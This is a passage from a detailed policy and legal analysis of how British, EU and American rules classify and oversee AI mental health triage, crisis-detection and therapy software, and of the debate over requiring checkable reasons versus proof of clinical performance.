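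A PHQ-9 depression score can pass the verification test. In the MHRA's example, the screen shows the user's nine answers, the points for each, the addition (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 12) and a key in which 10 to 14 means moderate depression. A user who had ticked "not at all" for the last question would notice if the screen showed 3 points for it. She can verify the arithmetic, but to know whether 10 is a sensible threshold for moderate depression, she has to trust the validation studies that the maker cites.

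A plain graph of her scores over several weeks also passes, but it fails if the software adds a red flag to any score more than a standard deviation above the average. The MHRA does not give a reason, but one may be that few people can work out a standard deviation in their heads.

### Examples that fail

In the MHRA's examples, an "e-coach" is a person who supports an app's users by message. A service in which the coach reads and answers every message within 24 hours has low functionality. Its functionality becomes high if the software also assesses users' answers and gives the coach a list of users at high risk. The MHRA's reason is that the coach has so many users that they do not check all the results. The coach could fairly easily check each person on the list, but would not notice someone the software had wrongly left off.

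Screening posts on a peer support forum raises a similar problem. An algorithm rates the risk of each post before it appears, and users cannot see how the algorithm works. The software publishes low-risk posts automatically and sends the others to an e-coach, so a dangerous post that is rated low-risk reaches the forum before any staff member sees it. Another version uses AI to tag posts by subject, age limit and likelihood of causing distress. It also has high functionality, because there are too many posts for moderators or users to verify the tags.

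The MHRA's example closest to American decision support is software that records and transcribes a consultation, then gives the clinician a summary with suggested diagnoses. In the example, the clinician cannot review the reasoning behind the suggestions, and the MHRA classes the functionality as high. The only change the agency listed for the July 2026 version was to the wording of this example. A developer might infer that the same software would fall outside device law if it showed its reasoning.

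### Whether any AI function can qualify

That inference is weak, because the guidance lists the use of AI as high functionality in itself. All its AI examples have high functionality, including a generative AI chatbot that only welcomes new users and collects their name, date of birth and symptoms. A fixed form that collects personal details has low functionality.

The MHRA writes that a task that cannot meet the six conditions belongs in one of the high categories, including AI. This might imply that an AI task that did meet them could stay out of those categories, but it would be very hard for a language model's rating to meet the sixth. To detect that an urgency score of 4 should have been 7, a psychologist would have to assess the patient, because there is no calculation to repeat. A paragraph of reasons might help her, but it could also make the 4 look right. In practice, no function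 that uses a language model is likely to count as easily verifiable.

A manufacturer can limit how much of its product falls under medical device law by keeping functions separate. A fixed PHQ-9 form can stay outside that law even if it is offered alongside a chatbot that is a device. But if a language model extracts facts from a clinician's notes and ordinary software then compares them with a guideline, the whole tool counts as high functionality because part of it uses AI.

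The American exemption can therefore cover more kinds of software, because it does not rule out AI, while the British category covers more kinds of users, because it does not require a professional. One of the MHRA's examples of low functionality is an app that asks three basic questions about how someone feels and suggests a module on sleep to a person who slept badly.

The American regulator expects a clinician checking a recommendation to judge the evidence for it, while the British regulator expects a user to be able to spot a wrong result.

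The category comes from British guidance, and only makers seeking the UKCA mark, which covers Great Britain, can use it. The MHRA states that makers seeking CE certification cannot rely on it. Northern Ireland applies EU device law and its CE mark, and the MHRA points out that many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so an app sold through them must comply with the rules in both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The maker of a PHQ-9 calculator sold this way may gain nothing from the British rule.

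### Risk classes and an authorised triage chatbot

If software counts as a medical device, its risk class determines who checks it. The maker of a Class I device certifies compliance itself and registers with the MHRA. A device in Class IIa or above also needs approval from an independent organisation called an approved body.

British rules put software that allows "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa. According to the MHRA, this includes software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis. In its example, which is close to mental health triage, software summarises patient information and reports the probability of various conditions, and professionals rely on this to triage patients and allocate treatment.

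A manufacturer that believes clinicians do not rely heavily on its software can put it in Class I, but it needs evidence before the launch and must keep monitoring use afterwards. The MHRA suggests that the software could ask clinicians to note what other decisive information they used, and flag cases in which they went against its output. British law therefore treats a clinician's independent judgement as a reason to put a device in a lower class. If clinicians accepted the software's rating 99 times out of 100, that count alone would not show whether they agreed with the rating or deferred to it.

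Limbic Access, the intake chatbot used in NHS Talking Therapies, has held both Class I and Class IIa UKCA marks. Med-Tech News' *Limbic achieves UKCA mark for mental health assessment software* reported the original Class I mark. According to the company's announcement, *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world* (Carrington, 2023), it became the first AI mental health chatbot with Class IIa status in January 2023. Limbic's entry in a catalogue for public sector buyers, Digital Marketplace's *Limbic Access AI conversational chatbot for mental health e-triage*, describes the chatbot as supporting clinical decisions and helping clinicians to prioritise high-risk patients, which fits the MHRA's account of Class IIa.

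Carrington reports that the chatbot predicts mental health disorders with 93% accuracy. That figure does not measure how often it misses someone in danger, because it can correctly identify depression and still misjudge the person's risk. Still, the certification shows that a company can lawfully sell an AI triage tool in Britain without making its output easy to verify, provided an approved body is satisfied with the product.

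Therapy chatbots seem to face lighter checks in Britain than software that helps to sort patients for treatment. The British classification rule for therapeutic devices covers those that deliver energy to the body, such as electrical brain stimulators. A chatbot delivers no energy, so one that provides therapy but makes no diagnosis appears to fall into Class I, the default. If so, it does not need independent approval, although the sorting software may.

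The MHRA does not assign a class to text-based crisis detectors. Its higher Class IIb covers monitoring vital physiological signs, such as breathing, when a change could mean immediate danger. A written message is not a physiological sign, so Class I or IIa seems more likely, depending on how far clinicians treat the alert as decisive.

These classes may change, because the MHRA is still developing the legal text for a new framework. BACP, the professional body for British counsellors, wants regulation to go further. It argues in *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health*, a response to an MHRA consultation, that current arrangements lack sufficient clarity and safeguards. The MHRA's project on digital mental health runs until autumn 2028. According to the project's web page, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the standard for clinical studies of these products is due in early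 2027 and will cover matters including control groups, safety measures and length of follow-up.

### European device law

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software in Class IIa if people use its information to make diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The MHRA covers these rules in its guidance because they apply in Northern Ireland. It concludes that almost all mental health software that counts as a device will be in Class IIa or above. Makers of devices in these classes need approval from a notified body, the EU equivalent of an approved body.

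Under Rule 11, the class of a piece of software depends on how much harm a decision based on its output could do, regardless of how easily a clinician can check that output. Read literally, the rule puts a suicide risk detector in Class III, because a patient could die if staff acted on a false negative. An intake tool that rates acute risk might also belong there. Its maker could reply that a clinician will assess the patient before anything irreversible happens, but that argument is less convincing if the rating also determines how long the patient waits.

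Rule 22 puts therapeutic devices in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. A therapy chatbot that assesses someone's symptoms and chooses the treatment could arguably qualify. It would be an unusual case, since the rule's examples are automated defibrillators and closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment using their own measurements.

### What the AI Act requires for clinicians

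The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), software is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment under certain EU product laws, including medical device law. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer interviewed in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), estimates that this covers devices of roughly Class IIa and above. Under Article 6(2), software is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, policing and some emergency services.

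Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, meaning organisations such as hospitals that use a system professionally, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", the developer of a language model could argue that its system has no such capacity and describe its overall performance instead.

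Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The article does not require anyone to check every output before it takes effect. A clinic could therefore supervise a therapy chatbot by reviewing sessions and intervening after alerts, if that were proportionate to the risk.

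Neither article is much use to a woman who downloads a therapy app for herself, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. Article 50 covers AI that interacts directly with people and has applied since 2 August 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms. It entitles her to know that she is dealing with AI, but not why the app suggested a particular exercise.

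### Whom Article 86 reaches

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the output, which can include decisions that a human formally makes.

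Point 5(d) of Annex III covers software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises emergency services, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply it to a "mental health crisis triage chatbot" that rates the severity and urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. In the example, the chatbot makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Someone whom such a chatbot placed low in the queue could therefore ask the service for an explanation.

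The position is less clear if the chatbot does make a clinical assessment, because it may then be a medical device. The draft guidelines quoted by Eglovitch classify emergency triage systems that meet the conditions of Article 6(1) as high-risk under that provision and Annex I, the list of product laws. Since Article 86 mentions only Annex III, patients might lose the right to an explanation when the triage becomes more clinical. A patient could argue that emergency triage is still listed in Annex III, whatever other rules apply. That is a reasonable reading of Article 86, and the guidelines are only a draft.

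Point 5(a), which concerns eligibility for essential public services, including health care, may cover some non-emergency intake for talking therapy. The European Commission's examples include software that assesses applications for health care to decide which need closer examination, and software that prioritises people for home care. An intake chatbot that decided who could use a public therapy service would resemble the first. Software that only matches people with suitable support services, without judging eligibility, is not covered.

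Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks from high-risk status. This is the closest EU law comes to the American idea of independent review. In one of the Commission's examples, software summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health care benefits. The software is exempt because it only summarises and the official must read the relevant information in the reports. A tool that rated patients' risk would not be exempt, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of their health.

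Crisis detection inside a general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside Annex III if it alerts a friend rather than an emergency service. Therapy chatbots are not on the list, so a patient could not use Article 86 to find out why one had chosen a certain exercise.

### When these duties apply

The EU postponed much of the AI Act shortly before it was due to take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the main high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for devices. The duties for devices may be lighter by then, because the regulation allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where device law already gives equivalent protection. Eglovitch also describes a December 2025 proposal to handle AI requirements for medical products mainly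 through device law.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But probably no one can use it yet, because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover the operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A patient who asked for an explanation today would probably do better to rely on data protection law.

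### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to these decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this requires in case C-203/22.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.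 Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

The organisation, for example a clinic using a company's triage model, cannot simply refuse by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

If the bereaved man in the invented intake case had used a therapy service in the EU, an adequate explanation would have told him that the software relied on his questionnaire score and on the fact that he had not mentioned a plan to end his life. It might also have told him that mentioning a plan would have changed the rating. He could then have corrected the impression that he was safe.

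It would be hard to give him this explanation if the chatbot ran on a language model. The service could not just pass on the model's stated reasons, because those might not describe the procedure it applied. Changing one of his answers and rerunning the software several times would show whether that answer affected the rating, but would not reveal the whole procedure.

He would also have to show that the decision was automated. It would not be if a clinician read his answers and decided on the appointment herself, but a decision can sometimes count as automated even when a person signs it off. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By analogy, a risk rating might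 count if clinicians nearly always followed it. The court has applied this reasoning to credit, and a patient would need to persuade it that a delayed appointment has similarly significant effects.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would add most where a person makes the decision but relies on the software. The court's 2025 ruling does not bind British courts, although British data protection law derives from the GDPR.

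### The three uses compared

The table's entries apply if a company sells a language model specifically for each use and makes medical claims for it. None of the three uses would count as easily verifiable in Britain. Several entries are interpretations of general rules that regulators and courts have not yet applied to such products.

| Use | British device class | EU device class | EU AI Act | Explanation for the person affected in the EU |
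|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | IIa if clinicians treat the output as decisive, otherwise I | IIa or higher | High-risk as a device; Annex III may also cover emergency triage or decisions on eligibility for public care | GDPR if the service relies strongly on the rating; Article 86 if Annex III applies |
| Crisis detection | Probably I or IIa | Arguably III | High-risk as a device; under Annex III if it sorts emergency contacts without clinical assessment | Article 86 for the Annex III version; GDPR if no human really decides |
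| Therapy chatbot | Apparently I, unless it also diagnoses | IIa or higher | High-risk as a device; not in Annex III | No right under Article 86; GDPR only for an automated decision with significant effects |

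## The case for requiring reasons a clinician can check

American, British and European law allow companies to sell some clinical software that gives no checkable reasons for its individual outputs. Some computer scientists and doctors want a stricter rule. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument for one.

### Rudin's argument against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) contrasts interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, with black boxes, which are too complicated to follow or which a company keeps secret. Developers often try to explain a black box by adding a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin thinks this cannot work reliably. If the second model always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If it matches nine times in ten, a tenth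 of the explanations are wrong and the user does not know which. Even a perfect match can mislead, because the second model may reach the same answers from different facts. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* also argues that explanations added afterwards cannot currently give a clinician the reasons behind a prediction about one patient.

Rudin's main evidence comes from criminal justice. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, to help decide bail and parole. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin concludes that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, particularly where the data consist of well-defined facts such as age. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain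 high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says more bluntly that black boxes "should not be used unless absolutely necessary".

A language model could not converse with a grieving man by following a list of three rules, so Rudin's argument applies best to the decisions that follow the conversation, such as how soon he should be seen and whether to alert anyone.

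### Support from doctors

In June 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy close to Rudin's. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that the AMA wants explainable AI with safety and efficacy data to be the "expected form" of clinical tools, with rare, justified exceptions. Under the policy, a qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it, and a regulator or specialty society, not the developer, should judge whether a tool meets that standard. The AMA does not consider trade secrecy a sufficient reason to withhold explanations, and it does not accept explanations as a substitute for clinical trials.

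Some psychiatrists make similar demands. In *Towards personalised predictive psychiatry in clinical practice*, Lane and Broome (2022) ask developers to choose simpler models wherever this does not reduce clinical usefulness. In *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026) write that psychiatry urgently needs transparent "glass-box" models. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) recommends rules on transparency, disclosure and audits, so that automated systems do not withhold needed care or override clinical judgement, but it does not call for reasons with each output.

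These writers rely on four arguments, which do not all call for the same kind of reason.

### Catching errors

Every tool is sometimes wrong, and clinics rely on clinicians to catch errors before they harm patients. A clinician can recognise an error only by comparing the reasons for the output with what she knows about the patient, so she cannot do this when the tool does not show its reasons.

Lane and Broome add that a high reported accuracy makes this problem worse, because a clinician who cannot question a prediction may feel pressure to follow it by default. Rudin points out that the COMPAS software does not use the seriousness of the current crime as an input, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust for it. Similarly, a psychologist whose patient has just lost his job needs to know whether the risk rating already takes that into account.

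The second premise is a little too strong, since the clinician could also find the error by assessing the patient from scratch. But that would take the time the tool was supposed to save. We would need experiments to find out how often clinicians catch errors when they do see reasons.

### Answering for the decision

A clinician has to justify her decisions to colleagues, patients and sometimes a coroner, and "the software rated him low risk" is not a clinical reason. So if she is to act on the rating, the software must give her reasons that she can assess and adopt as her own.

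Hider, Wright and Needle (2025), in *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)*, point out that a serious incident investigation would still hold the clinician accountable if an AI system had missed the warning sign. Lane and Broome describe the opposite pressure. If software predicts a bad outcome with high confidence, a psychiatrist who wants to discharge the patient must justify overriding it and may fear legal action. The patient could then stay in hospital longer than necessary. If the psychiatrist could see the reasons for the prediction, she could record why they do not apply.

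Doctors justify some decisions by citing a test's track record, even though they cannot explain how it works. The AMA council whose report led to the 2025 policy acknowledged that medicine has experience with "unexplainable phenomena" and doubted that explainable AI was feasible for every medical use. It still objected that without explanations "the clinician's training and expertise is removed from decision-making".

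### Consent

Valid consent requires a patient to understand why the clinician is proposing a treatment. A clinician cannot explain a recommendation if she does not know what it is based on, so a patient who agrees to it has not given informed consent. Lane and Broome make this argument, and *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* reaches the same conclusion.

The argument is stronger if the clinician has accepted the software's choice without forming her own view, because she then has no reasons of her own to give.

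The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists, in *Using AI in Healthcare*, questions whether most people can give truly informed consent to something as complex as AI data processing. But a patient deciding between talking therapy and medication needs to know only which facts about her case favoured one treatment over the other, and she can understand those without understanding the data processing. Lane and Broome also want clinicians to explain that a prediction is only a probability, because a patient who thinks a predicted relapse is certain may stop trying to prevent it.

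### Contesting the grounds

A person should be able to challenge a decision to detain them in hospital, send police to check on them or refuse them care. They cannot rebut a claim they have not seen, so if software contributed to the decision, they must be able to learn what its contribution was based on.

Much of the value of checkable reasons is that they let people correct simple mistakes. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries on the COMPAS survey are wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. In mental health care, software might prompt a police visit because a woman wrote "I'm ending it tonight" about a relationship. If she could see that the software had flagged this phrase, she could clear up the misunderstanding in a sentence.

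This argument requires faithful reasons, because a plausible justification that played no part in the alert would lead the person flagged to rebut the wrong thing. In an emergency, she can contest the alert only after the police have come, so the argument does not always require reasons in advance. A reliable record she can obtain later would meet most of the need.

The AMA applied similar reasoning to health insurers in June 2026. It wants laws requiring insurers that use AI in refusing care to give the doctor and patient the clinical logic, the evidence and the software's version history (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

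### Why psychiatry sharpens these arguments

Doctors can often check software that reads scans by ordering a biopsy, but psychiatrists usually have no laboratory test to check a diagnosis of depression, because it rests on conversation, observation and judgement. Chen and colleagues cite an attempt to identify depression from the brain scans of 1,801 people, in which the software was right only about 62% of the time. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues similarly that explanations matter more in poorer countries because doctors there have fewer tests to confirm an AI system's output.

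The link between psychiatric symptoms and disorders is also only probabilistic. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) argues that this increases the need for models that people can understand. If a patient's beliefs could fit either psychosis or depression, the clinician needs to see what led the software to favour one.

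Hider and colleagues add that safety in mental health care often depends on weak signals, such as a single sentence in a long record. A score alone does not show whether the software used that sentence. Reading too much into a weak signal can also do harm, as when a clinician mistakes grief for severe depression and starts unnecessary treatment.

Psychiatric reasons are harder to check when they depend on interpreting a patient's words. A clinician can confirm that a patient wrote a certain sentence, but she cannot confirm in the same way that it expressed hopelessness. Useful reasons would therefore keep the patient's words separate from the software's interpretation of them.

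### Letting a protocol make the decision

Joyce and colleagues would let an opaque model reduce complicated data to a few meaningful facts, but they recommend that an interpretable model use those facts to reach the decision. The preference for readable decisions is old in psychiatry. The developers of DIAGNO-II, a diagnostic program described in 1972, compared a decision tree with two statistical methods. None performed clearly better, so they preferred the tree, which was closest to how they believed clinicians reason.

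UpDoc, a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes, is built with such a division. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a conversation service and a separate clinical service. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rules for adjusting the dose and the safety protocols. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, and can do so by voice or chat. The software applies the clinician's rules to this information and tells the patient what dose to take.

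According to the summary that FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the instructions depend "solely" on the prescriber's protocol. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention. The clinician can see a dated log of the readings, symptoms, instructions and changes to the plan. The clearance allows the company to make certain later changes without a new application, but the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

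Neither FDA document mentions a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for a device that uses language models with patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* notes that a patent describes the same division, in which a language model manages the conversation and a clinical algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator. The company did no clinical testing, so the clearance is not evidence that patients do better with the device.

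A mental health intake tool could work the same way. A language model would extract and quote facts from the conversation, and a published protocol would set the urgency. The protocol might require a same-day call to anyone who says they see no point in living.

The weak point is the step where the language model turns a patient's words into recorded facts. A diabetic patient can check the recorded glucose reading against the meter. But if a language model records "I haven't seen the point of most days" as poor motivation, the protocol will apply the wrong rule and nothing will reveal the error. UpDoc's lock would also be hard to copy in mental health care, because people in distress say many things that no protocol lists, and a strict version would refer almost everyone to a human.

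The design suits triage and crisis alerts better than therapy. A protocol can select the next exercise in a therapy session, as the decision tree in Limbic's Unpacked does, but it cannot determine the wording of every reply.

### The objection from accuracy and flexibility

A simple protocol may miss people whom a more complex model would find. Chen and colleagues, who favor transparent models, concede that complex ones often predict better. They cite a study of 1,818 emergency department patients in which a combination of machine learning methods predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians alone. A simple model with the same information might have done as well, however. Lane and Broome report early signs that simpler psychiatric models are about as accurate as complex ones. Neither finding settles the question for language models, which may have an advantage because they can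 use details of wording that a form would not capture.

Rudin's proposal can accommodate this. It prohibits a black box only if an interpretable model performs equally well, so a developer could still use an opaque risk model, but only after showing that the best available protocol missed more people in danger. This requirement is weaker than demanding checkable reasons in every case, but it is easier to defend because it does not allow more missed crises in exchange for clearer explanations. Critics would go further and make proof of performance the main condition.

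Protocols can also be too rigid. Hider and colleagues note that most patients in mental health care have more than one condition, so clinicians usually build an individual account of how each person's difficulties arose. No fixed protocol can do that. This rigidity matters less when a service decides who gets a call today, since patients with the same warning signs should get the same response. A language model could draft the individual account, and the clinician could question the model about the draft and search the record for anything it had missed.

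### The objection from information overload

A psychologist with a dozen new referrals cannot study 130 factors for each one. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* warns that new technologies may produce more data than people can understand. Rudin recommends building models with few parts, because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two.

An intake tool might show the rule that applied, the two or three remarks that triggered it and any unanswered questions, with a link to the full conversation. Joyce and colleagues suggest presenting risks as frequencies, such as 8 people in 100, and letting clinicians change a symptom to see how the result changes. Lane and Broome want research into how much detail professionals find useful.

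A short explanation leaves out less when a protocol determines the rating, because the rule and the facts that triggered it are the whole basis of the rating and fit on one screen. A short summary of a language model's own judgement would omit most of what produced it.

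## The case for requiring proof of performance instead

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although nobody is certain why it works. They use it because trials show that it does. Some philosophers, lawyers and doctors think regulators should judge medical AI in the same way, by how well it performs, and should not reject a tool just because nobody can explain its individual outputs.

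### Medicines that nobody can explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in 2019. He accepts that experts in some fields can explain their decisions fully. A structural engineer knows which forces act on a bridge and can calculate whether it will stand. But doctors know much less about causes, so they often find out that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain.

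Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol in the hope of preventing it. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

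London adds that clinicians' own judgement is hard to inspect. A psychiatrist who decides that a trial result does not apply to an older patient with two other illnesses may be unable to say how she weighed these facts. Testers can at least run software on the same thousand cases repeatedly. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients can die when a clinic uses the less accurate of two tools.

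However, the comparison with lithium shows only that a psychiatrist can do without knowing how a treatment works. She cannot explain how lithium acts on the brain, but she can tell a patient that she suggests it because he has had two manic episodes and trials found that lithium makes more of them less likely. A risk rating alone does not give her a comparable reason. The comparison therefore does not show that she can do without knowing which facts about the patient the rating depends on.

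People who rely on testing can also approve the wrong tool. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the hospital records, patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

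The same error could occur in predicting suicide risk. If a service phones everyone who has recently taken an overdose, its records may make a recent overdose look protective. A defender of testing can answer that the test was badly chosen, and that developers should measure what happens to patients when staff act on the ratings. That is right, but such a study is slower and more expensive than checking predictions against old records.

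### Why critics distrust added explanations

Explanations might still be worth requiring if they were reliable, but in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that they are. They think current methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decisions concern individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals.

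If a risk tool highlights the words "no point" in a patient's message without showing why they raised the score, the clinician may well think of a sensible reason herself and assume that is why the score rose.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticise the same added explanations that Rudin rejects. They argue that these explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Two nearly identical inputs can also receive conflicting explanations. After a mistake, an investigator who trusts the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place. If regulators required explanations, they could exclude accurate models that are too complex for a simple approximation.

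Rudin's solution is to use models that people can follow. Babic and colleagues instead want regulators to require well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and to ask how a device performs when its intended users use it. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs, which many doctors trust because the FDA approved them, even without knowing the details of the trials.

They make an exception for software that decides who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine. In those cases they prefer a model that people can follow, even if it is less accurate, because fairness requires a procedure with reasons known in advance. Therapy appointments are scarce too, and moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down, so these critics of explanation would probably want triage to order the list by a published rule.

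Defenders of explanations have replied. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still improve users' working knowledge of a system, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and software, and help clinicians justify decisions. Experiments are needed to settle the claim about accuracy. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that explanations help people keep control of AI tools, and that clinical validation alone cannot ensure this control.

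*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the whole dispute, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations. How independently a tool acts is also central to the FDA's latest thinking.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA set out its ideas on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This discussion paper does not count as guidance, even in draft, and the agency says it proposes no policy change and does not address whether current law would permit the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance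 took years to follow.

The FDA would assess each function on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that does not direct action, such as a risk score for a future heart attack
- information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
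- action under a professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would look at an output's substance rather than its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a specific and personal output can direct action even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that.

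The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency connects this idea with independent review, the fourth criterion for exempt decision support. Under that criterion, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether software is a device, and under this idea a user's ability to check would also help determine how much evidence a device needs.

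Triage could fall in several places on this grid. A rating that a psychologist reads before choosing an appointment provides information. If the rating includes an instruction to call the patient today, it directs action. Software that books the appointment takes action, and does so autonomously if no clinician approves the booking. An error means a longer wait for most patients but could mean death for a few, so a tool that handles every referral should be placed near the severe end.

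Crisis alerts direct people to act, and the consequences of error are severe. Software that contacted emergency services automatically would belong in the highest-risk category. The FDA wants to count both missed crises and false alarms, since a missed crisis delays care and a false alarm can cause anxiety, waste resources and erode trust. In mental health care, a false alarm can also send police to someone's home.

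Therapy chatbots are the hardest to place on the grid because a single conversation can move across it. A chatbot might begin by explaining what a panic attack is and end by advising the user to stop taking a drug. The FDA is considering whether to assess such products over realistic conversations instead of single replies. Most therapy falls between low-risk breathing exercises and high-risk advice about medication, and chatbots often deliver it with no clinician present.

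### Examining software as medicine examines doctors

The FDA's proposed evaluation is modelled on medical training, in which doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and are reassessed later. Developers would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not only the underlying language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out ten elements for the exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking. Developers would use the elements that suit the product's purpose and risk.

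| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Whether the product escalates in time, without false reassurance or needless alarms |
| Staying within scope | Whether it resists manipulation and drift in long conversations, without refusing proper requests |
| Calibration and deferral | Whether it admits uncertainty and defers to clinicians when it should |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether it follows current guidelines and knows which treatments are unsafe for whom |
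| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions and avoids settling on an answer too early |
| Working with numbers | Whether it calculates doses correctly and notices implausible values |
| Communication | Whether people understand it, and whether it pressures them or encourages over-reliance |
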